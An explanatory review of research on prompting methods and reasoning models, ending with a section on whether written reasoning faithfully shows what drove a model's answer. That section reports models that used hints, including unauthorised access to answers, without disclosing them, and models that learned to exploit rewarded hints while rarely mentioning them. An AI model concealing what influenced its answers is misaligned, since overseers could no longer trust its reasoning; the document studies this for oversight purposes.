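Most papers that propose a prompt use their own models, wording and rules for reading the answers, so their results are hard to compare. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) kept these fixed and changed only the prompt. It used ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with about 4,300 questions in total, in subjects such as medicine, physics and industrial sensors. The study made 480,927 evaluations, each based on one final response.

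Of the eight prompts, the baseline asks only for the letter of the answer. Three ask for step-by-step reasoning: one plainly, one "as a reliability engineer", and one with inductive reasoning. Plan-and-Solve prompting has the model make a plan, and analogical prompting has it recall similar problems. Another prompt repeats the question. The last has the model write a background document and then use it to answer.

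Preet and colleagues ran all eight prompts on eight ordinary models from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families. They also ran them on four open-weight reasoning models, two from GPT-OSS and two from Qwen3, with reasoning switched on. The first row of the table shows average accuracy, and the other rows show how many points each prompt added or subtracted.

| Prompt | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
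| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 48.27% | 70.84% |
| Analogical | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Step by step, as an engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Step by step, inductive | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Self-written background document | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Repeated question | −1.15 | −0.39 |

For ordinary models, the five prompts that ask for reasoning scored within 0.77 points of one another, and the differences are not statistically significant. Asking for a plan or for similar problems was no better than a one-sentence request for reasoning.

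The background document significantly lowered the accuracy of reasoning models, and none of the other prompts made a significant difference. Preet and colleagues suggest that the document did harm because it changes the context of the question, while the other prompts only add an instruction. A mistake in the document can mislead the model, much as a faulty restatement can.

The other prompts may still have a small effect. Judging by the reported difference and its p-value, the true average effect of the plain step-by-step prompt on these reasoning models could be anything from a loss of about 1.1 points to a gain of about 0.8, which rules out a gain of four points.

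The comparison is also weakened because the two groups contain different models. The reasoning models were much more accurate to begin with, so their general ability could partly explain the lack of gain. A better test would run every prompt on the same models with reasoning on and off.

Small decisions about scoring can matter more than the prompt. The analogical prompt leads a model to write several answers in the required format, one for each similar problem and one for the real question. Preet and colleagues scored the last answer. Scoring the first instead would have changed measured accuracy with the analogical prompt by more than 30 points, and the other results by no more than 0.2.

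The study doesn't test self-refinement, filtering out irrelevant text, decomposition over several calls, or methods that vote among answers or search through partial solutions. All its questions are multiple choice. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, however, found that guidance based on successful reasoning raised strong models' scores on open-ended dilemmas. Preet and colleagues gave commercial reasoning models only the answer-only prompt, so their results don't show how GPT-5.4 or Claude would respond to the other seven prompts.

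### What does switching reasoning on add?

Preet and colleagues could compare two commercial models with and without reasoning. With a medium reasoning budget, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose 12.74 points, from 61.20% to 73.94%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.10 points, on nine of the ten benchmarks.

A larger reasoning budget mattered much less. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.48 to 2.10 points for four commercial models. The models used 7% to 20% of the larger budget on average, so the limit rarely constrained them. With the smaller budget, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 406 reasoning tokens per question and got 68.11% right, the same score it got without reasoning tokens.

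The reasoning setting helped GPT-5.4 about three times as much as the best prompt helped the ordinary models. It helped Claude Sonnet 4 about half as much as that prompt helped them. Reasoning was therefore the "dominant lever", as Preet and colleagues call it, only for GPT-5.4.

The Claude result may also understate what reasoning adds, because a model can still write its working in the visible answer when the reasoning setting is off. Preet and colleagues checked that both models produced no hidden reasoning tokens in that case. They left the August 2025 version of GPT-5 out of this comparison because it produced hidden reasoning on 18.2% of questions even when set to produce none.

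### Is a direct answer really direct?

Researchers measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by subtracting a model's accuracy with direct answers from its accuracy with reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined how 20 published comparisons obtained the direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning first. On the pencil problem, for example, a model told to give only the final number might still write all five calculations and then "36". Researchers making the comparison would count this as a direct answer, and chain-of-thought prompting would appear to add nothing.

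Ariel and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt tells the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, the researchers write the opening of the answer into the model's reply, let the model continue from there, and cut it off after 16 more tokens.

One study tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. On the two mathematics benchmarks, 43% of requested answers were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. When the prompt included an instruction not to show working "under any circumstances", a third of the models' answers to the mathematics problems were still long.

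Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. According to a model that Ariel and colleagues used as a judge, 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500 contained a step towards the solution. Most of the others only added text, such as a restatement of the question. But the long answers were much more accurate than immediate ones. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when forced to answer the same questions immediately and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting.

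Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.7 points compared with requesting an answer and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. When they only requested an answer, the model still responded at length to 79% of the questions, so it was already reasoning on many of them.

A simple formula accounts for most of that difference. Let *C* be accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, *F* accuracy with forced answers, and *w* the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then accuracy with requested answers is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*. The gain over requested answers is therefore

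*C* − [*wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*] = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*)

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the formula gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The table applies the formula to all three benchmarks. The last two rows come from samples of 100 questions.

| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over forced answers | Gain the formula predicts over requested answers | Measured gain over requested answers |
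| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

The formula failed on HotpotQA, the study's fourth benchmark. Many answers there are long names, so a long reply often contains no reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also added little on this benchmark.

The gain over requested answers measures the benefit of adding "think step by step" to a prompt that would otherwise ask for the answer alone. The gain over forced answers is closer to a measure of what written reasoning contributes. A model that reasons without being told to can gain very little from the prompt even if it depends heavily on the reasoning.

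Confusing requested direct answers with forced ones can lead to wrong conclusions about which models benefit. When Ariel and colleagues switched from one to the other, about one in five pairs of models swapped order when ranked by gain. The choice can also reverse the sign of an effect. Showing models five GSM8K questions with only their final answers lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when the prompt requested a direct answer, but raised it by 2.87 points when the answer was forced. The examples had stopped models from reasoning without being asked, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

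Suppose a company can afford chain-of-thought prompting for only a third of its models and wants to choose those that gain most. If it measures gains against forced answers but its users will request answers instead, multiplying each gain by 1 − *w* helps it choose better. On MATH-500, this adjustment reduced the loss from bad choices from 13.2 to 0.8 points per chosen model.

### Models that keep thinking

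*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how completely users can stop a model from reasoning in its visible answer. It tests six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether any text besides the answer contained a real inference, such as a calculation or a comparison of options. Its judgements agreed with those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

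The table shows how often the visible text contained an inference when reasoning was switched off, and how often it still did when the prompt also told the model to answer "without any reasoning". The last two columns show accuracy for the four models where the researchers could write the start of the reply.

| Type of question | Inference with reasoning off | Inference when also told not to reason | Accuracy with reasoning off | Accuracy with the reply started for the model |
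| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

On open-ended problems, turning off the reasoning setting did little to stop the models from reasoning. Firmly instructing them not to reason was more effective, but it also lowered average accuracy on these problems by about 15 points among the five models whose reasoning could be switched off completely. The instruction made little difference to accuracy on the other two types of question.

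The type of answer requested affects how often a model's response contains an inference, even when the question stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote numerical multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B. The share of responses containing an inference was 36.9% when the model only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct and 90.1% when it had to produce the number itself.

These results suggest that the answer-only scores in *ReasonLab* are less distorted than scores on open-ended mathematics would be, because its questions are multiple-choice and its prompt requests only the letter. Lei and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 mostly gave bare answers to multiple-choice questions when reasoning was off, even if the prompt told it to think step by step. The model's 12.74-point gain in *ReasonLab* is therefore probably close to the full effect of reasoning. Their finding also means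 that a prompt can't always replace the reasoning setting.

Forcing a model to answer without reasoning can lower accuracy for other reasons too. On yes-or-no questions, a firm instruction removed nearly all visible reasoning without lowering accuracy, but accuracy fell by about nine points when the researchers began the reply for the model. The unusual format must have caused at least some of that drop. Lei and colleagues scored only the first answer, which some models left blank or corrected later. Ariel and colleagues also warn that starting a reply and cutting it short can change how a model answers. The gain over forced answers is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of what reasoning contributes.

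Both comparisons are becoming harder to run on the newest models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Anthropic models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests in which the developer has started the final reply. Several of these models, including Claude Opus 5.5, always have reasoning available. OpenAI lists effort levels from "low" to "max" for GPT-6.1 Sol, but none that turns reasoning off. Researchers can ask such models for a direct answer but can't guarantee that they get one.

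### Mathematics and programming

In a small study, *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested a step-by-step prompt on harder problems without answer options. They gave Grok-4.1 a set of 39 problems of roughly International Mathematical Olympiad difficulty, using four values of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

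With reasoning on, the model answered 21, 23, 23 and 20 problems correctly at the four temperatures using the plain prompt, and 21, 21, 20 and 23 when "Solve this step by step" was added. Salah and Muneer conclude that users should choose the prompt and the temperature together. But the largest difference is three problems, and the model answered each problem only once per setting, so chance could easily explain the pattern. Over all four temperatures, the model got 87 of 156 attempts right with the plain prompt and 85 with the step-by-step prompt.

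Switching reasoning on had a far larger effect, raising accuracy from 7.4% to 55.1% over both prompts and all temperatures. This fits the results for GPT-5.4, and here the models had no list of answers to choose from.

Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) still recommend chain-of-thought prompts for some reasoning models in programming. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, they had 16 models write code for 350 quantum computing exercises. They compared a chain-of-thought prompt with three versions of a plain request and three prompts that included one, three or five solved examples.

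Chain-of-thought prompting gave the best result for three models. Cruz-Benito and Faro class two of them, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as trained to reason, so they recommend the prompt for such models. They measured its effect against the best of the other six prompts, which is a hard standard because the best of six results probably includes some luck. The last column of the table therefore gives the average for the other six prompts, calculated from the published scores.

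| Model | Chain of thought | Best other prompt | Average of the other six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 75.1% | 71.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.3% | 59.7% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.9% | 78.0% | 74.4% |

The gains for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro look fairly solid on this measure, though each model tried each exercise only once per prompt. But the recommendation doesn't follow from them, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-20B are also reasoning models, and with the prompt GPT-5.5 did slightly worse and GPT-OSS-20B did about the same. Whether a model has been trained to reason is evidently a poor guide to whether this prompt will improve its code.

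Some of the harm came from mixing explanations with code. Across all models, chain-of-thought responses caused 245 errors from undefined names, compared with 61 for the prompt with five examples. The models had apparently introduced some of these names in their reasoning but never defined them in the code. A reasoning model that plans in a separate hidden section has less need to put explanations next to its code.

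### Do prompting techniques age?

Prompts that ask for reasoning should become less useful if newer models reason without being told to. *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, supports this. According to a summary by Ariel and colleagues, it found that chain-of-thought prompting helped ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, but did almost nothing for dedicated reasoning models. Models were free to reason even when the prompt didn't ask them to, so the comparison shows that the prompt has become less useful, not that reasoning has.

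*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested the idea on three pairs of older and newer models. The models wrote Python functions taken from real software projects, and the researchers ran tests to see whether they worked. The researchers tried a step-by-step prompt, a prompt with two solved examples, and a contrastive prompt, which shows the model both correct and incorrect explanations.

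Rudyk and colleagues report relative changes. The table gives the difference from a plain request in percentage points, calculated from their counts and averaged over three runs of 195 functions.

| Model | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
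| Mistral 7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models gain less from structured prompts, while Qwen models continue to benefit. Their results only partly support the claim about GPT. Solved examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more, and the step-by-step prompt had not helped GPT-3.5 Turbo to begin with. The claim about Qwen is harder to accept, because all three prompts lowered Qwen2's score.

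The Mistral pair gives the clearest sign that the step-by-step prompt helps newer models less. The prompt raised Mistral 7B's score by 3.4 points and lowered Mistral Large's by 1.5. But Mistral Large is also far bigger, so the change may reflect its size more than its release date.

Examples with explanations held up better than a bare instruction to reason, and helped all three newer models. One likely reason is that they show the model what a good answer to this kind of task looks like, which it can't work out by thinking for longer. All six models predate 2025 and none was trained to reason as o1 was, so the study can't show how well these techniques work on later models.

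### The cost in time and tokens

A prompt can lengthen responses even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In the quantum programming study, chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy by less than one point over a plain request, but responses were about 45% longer, averaging 923 tokens instead of 638. Most of the extra text was explanation rather than code.

The number of reasoning tokens a model needs for each additional right answer can depend heavily on its reasoning budget. With the smallest budget in *ReasonLab*, GPT-5.4 wrote at most about 250 reasoning tokens per question and its accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without reasoning, or roughly 2,000 tokens for each additional right answer. Moving to the medium budget took at least 342 more tokens per question and added 0.57 points, or at least 60,000 tokens for each additional right answer.

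Those figures leave out the visible answers, and they come from multiple-choice questions. On olympiad problems, a model may need many more tokens before its accuracy rises at all. Still, the figures show that a single average for the tokens used in reasoning isn't very useful, because the first few hundred can raise accuracy a lot even when the next few hundred add little.

More tokens also usually take longer to generate. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes reasoning models as generally slower and more expensive than its GPT models. The delay may not matter for a report that takes an hour to write, but it does for a chatbot that handles simple requests or a survey simulation that makes thousands of predictions.

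### What do developers now recommend?

The companies that build these models have changed their advice. As recently as October 2025, Anthropic had a guide advising developers to include "Think step-by-step" in the prompt or to outline specific steps for Claude to follow, and warned that "Without outputting its thought process, no thinking occurs!" This advice was reasonable for a model with no separate reasoning.

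Anthropic's current guide recommends general instructions such as "think thoroughly," which it says often produce better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. Asking Claude to reason in its answer is now a fallback for when the built-in reasoning is off. Some models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning, so an old prompt can fail on a new model.

OpenAI's advice has moved in the same direction, though not consistently. For its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI said that "think step by step" was unnecessary and could sometimes lower performance. It also suggested trying prompts without examples first. But according to The Decoder, its later guide for GPT-5.1 encouraged developers to prompt for planning before each use of a tool and for reflection on the result. That instruction is narrower than "think step by step". It concerns when an agent should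 pause between actions, since a model that reasons well about a question may still act too quickly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* again recommends less procedure, stating that short prompts focused on the outcome usually work better than ones with a lot of process. In its description of the model, OpenAI advises developers to specify the expected result, the criteria for success and any side effects they will allow, and to leave out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". For example, if a company needs an assistant to check a customer's identity before discussing an account, the prompt has to include that rule because the model can't discover it by reasoning.

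This advice fits the *ReasonLab* results, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because the companies, which presumably test their prompts, give these recommendations without the scores behind them. Each company's advice also describes what usually works on its own models. Anthropic tells developers that if a technique's description names a particular model, they should assume it was measured on that model and test it before using it on another.

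The guides still include the other procedures. For long documents, Anthropic recommends having Claude quote the relevant passages before it starts the task, which is a form of context identification. For complex research, it suggests a prompt that tells the model to break the task down, keep several hypotheses and regularly criticise its own approach. It also says that splitting a task into separate calls is useful when a developer needs to inspect the intermediate results. The most common use of separate calls is self-refinement against set criteria.

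Anthropic also recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, and says this reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. That claim is more optimistic than most research on self-correction, but stated criteria give the model something specific to check, unlike the instruction "review your answer". Anthropic advises developers to delete such verification instructions for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work without being told. The instructions can make it check too much and respond more slowly.

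## Do these prompts make a model's reasoning easier to check?

A slow-thinking prompt can be useful even if it doesn't make answers more accurate, because a person can check the written steps. If a model writes that 6 × 24 = 156, a reader can spot the mistake without knowing how the model produced it. The steps are less useful for finding out why the model gave its answer, because they often leave out something that influenced it. In a 2023 experiment, having a model answer subquestions in separate calls reduced this problem but made its answers somewhat less accurate. There is much weaker evidence that asking for more analysis or self-criticism helps.

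If a model ranks job applicants and explains each ranking by citing the applicant's experience, a reader can check that the experience is real, but not whether the applicant's name affected the ranking. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them with reasoning that never mentioned the bias.

Faithfulness is how closely a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Researchers have no direct record of what determined the answer, so they test faithfulness indirectly.

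### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same in either test, the model may not have relied on its written reasoning.

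In one question, 30% of a population owned a TV, and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the answer depended on the written steps.

The models' reliance on their written reasoning varied widely. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight benchmarks, it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. A model that can already answer a question directly probably needs the steps less. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 study that also inserts errors into the reasoning, likewise links the reasoning's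 influence to task difficulty.

Lanham and colleagues also found no gain from replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, and almost no loss from paraphrasing it. The model's choice of words therefore didn't seem to carry useful hidden information.

Neither editing test is conclusive. A model may give the same answer without its written steps because it does the same calculation internally, in which case the steps described it accurately. A model may also correct the inserted mistake in the next sentence, so that its answer stays the same even though it used the text.

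### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues added a hint to the prompt that pushed the model towards a particular option, such as a user's suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A. If the model switches to the suggested option and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

This can reveal a problem that the editing test misses. A hint may lead a model to write a biased argument, and its final answer may depend heavily on that argument. The model would then pass the editing test without mentioning the hint.

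*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the reasoning in responses that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the reasoning as faithful. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that none of the reasoning affects the answer, but a reader who needs to know about the hint still won't learn about it from the text.

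### Answering subquestions separately

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with two kinds of decomposition:

- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes subquestions and answers them in a single response, then gives its final answer.
- **Factored decomposition.** One call lists the subquestions, and separate calls answer them without seeing the original question. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer before the next round of calls. A last call receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

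One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Suppose the user adds, "I think the answer is no." With factored decomposition, the model looks up when each band formed in a separate call that doesn't contain this opinion, so the opinion can't influence the answers, 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. The model could still side with the user in the last call, but it would have to contradict the dates included in that call, which a reader could easily notice.

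The researchers used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and tested it on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. The truncation score in the table summarises how often cutting the reasoning short changed the answer, so a higher score means the model relied more on its written reasoning. The last two rows show changes in percentage points.

| Measure | Direct answer, with examples | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
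| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when the answer to every example is A | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Factored decomposition did best on every measure of faithfulness, although the differences in the last row are small and Radhakrishnan and colleagues think the gain there is noise. Answers from chain-of-thought decomposition depended more on the written steps than ordinary chain-of-thought answers did, but a user's wrong suggestion also harmed them more. Writing subquestions evidently wasn't enough to prevent this. Factored decomposition probably did better because the suggestion was left out of the calls that answered the subquestions.

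Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain-of-thought prompting, so it kept only a third of the 6.3 points that chain-of-thought prompting gained over direct answers. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

These results come from one model without built-in reasoning, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication on newer models. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports a different benefit, that dividing a question helps models say when they don't know the answer. This could help with oversight, but it isn't a test of faithfulness, and its main experiments used subquestions that people had checked.

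### Dividing work so that people can judge it

The idea of overseeing a hard task through its parts is older than chain-of-thought prompting. It rests on the factored cognition hypothesis, that tasks can be split into small, mostly independent subtasks. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train AI on tasks too large for one person to judge.

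Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person's quick judgement may be poor, and real results could take ten years to arrive. The method works like this:

1. A person divides the question into subquestions about usefulness, cost and risks.
2. Copies of the AI answer them. The question about cost can lead to smaller ones, such as what comparable projects cost to build.
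3. The person combines the answers and makes the necessary value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable.
4. The developers train the AI to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved AI then help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

The person never has to judge a whole design unaided. But the trained AI may not solve the problem in the same parts, and its users don't see them. Amplification is therefore meant to make the training more trustworthy, whereas factored decomposition is meant to make each answer easier to inspect.

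The main objection is that some problems don't split into parts that a person can judge separately. A timetable and a station layout might each look sound but cause delays together. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem. They also acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks. The experiments used five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and an algorithm divided them instead of a person.

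They reply that the division doesn't have to be efficient, as long as it helps at all. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their answer is still useful for training. The copies can also work one after another, so later questions can build on earlier answers. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though they also have to manage politics and conflicting interests.

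This answers the complaint about efficiency well. It is less convincing for flaws that arise only when parts interact, because someone still has to think to ask about the interaction. The results of the 2023 experiment are only modestly encouraging. Separate subquestions scored about two points higher than direct answers but lower than a single chain of thought, even though two of the four benchmarks were well suited to decomposition.

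### What do reasoning models reveal?

Reasoning models write far more before they answer, and they also seem to mention more of what influenced the answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested seven types of cue, including misleading examples. The reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o.

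In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints about the answer that it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Some hints gave a professor's opinion, while others said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Responses that didn't disclose the hint were longer on average than those that did, so long reasoning doesn't show that a model has disclosed what it used.

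Training on hard mathematics and programming problems made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time in most test settings.

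Acknowledgment rates also differ between models, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 open-weight models tested in *Lie to Me* (2026). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in another 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint at all. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of cases. This is a problem for users of commercial models that show at most a summary of their reasoning.

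The hints in these studies were artificial, and the questions were mostly multiple choice. Anthropic plausibly suggests that models may be unable to hide their real reasoning on tasks hard enough to require it, but in its own tests, models disclosed using the hints less often, on average, on harder questions.

### When the text only looks careful

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell which reasoning steps mattered to the model's answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. They compared how often the model reached its original answer in the two sets.

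In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this sentence had no effect on the likely answer. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and that sentence raised the chance of its original answer from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look similar, and the best AI judges were only somewhat better than chance at finding the steps that mattered. Models trained for this task did much better on wrong solutions but still poorly on correct ones.

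An answer can depend on a step that has no measured effect. The pencil problem requires calculating 6 × 24, but a good model would do that every time it continued, so writing the result down wouldn't change the chance of a right answer. On AIME problems, almost every response contained at least one step that changed the likely answer, while such steps were less common on the easier GSM8K. This fits the earlier evidence that models rely more on written reasoning when a task is hard.

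*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether a prompt could make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 100 reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers then removed one step at a time. When the prompt told the model to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer only rose from 14.1% to 15.4%. Asking the model to go through the signs of sentiment one by one raised this share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

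Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that prompting can't create faithfulness is too strong, because it rests on one model and one easy task. Removing single steps can also make useful reasoning look unnecessary. If "6 × 24 = 144" is deleted from a solution to the pencil problem, 144 still appears in the later subtraction, so the model may still reach the right answer.

Some of their other results look like errors in reading the answers. They credit o4-mini with genuine reasoning about reviews, partly because it reached its original answer from a single step only 1.6% of the time. But random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match the original answer about half the time.

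Self-criticism can be equally misleading. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the reflections written by eight reasoning models confirmed an answer the model had already reached. Some of these reflections may have been real checks, but words such as "let me verify" don't show that the model might have changed its answer.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that when models reflected on a failed attempt and failed again, they usually failed in the same way, with a repeat rate of 85% over 567 attempts. In one case, o4-mini mentioned a rule against copying existing test questions while choosing one of them. *ReFlect* (2026) added a five-point self-check after every three steps. The models wrote longer and more structured text, but their answers didn't improve. That pilot had only ten problems for each combination of model, method and subject.

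A prompt that asks for analysis or self-criticism may produce text that sounds careful but has little effect on the answer. It is safer to ask for things a reader can check independently, such as calculations, exact quotations or test results. To find out whether a fact influenced the answer, a user can remove it from the prompt and run the model again several times. For example, an employer worried about bias could compare how the model ranks applicants with and without their names.
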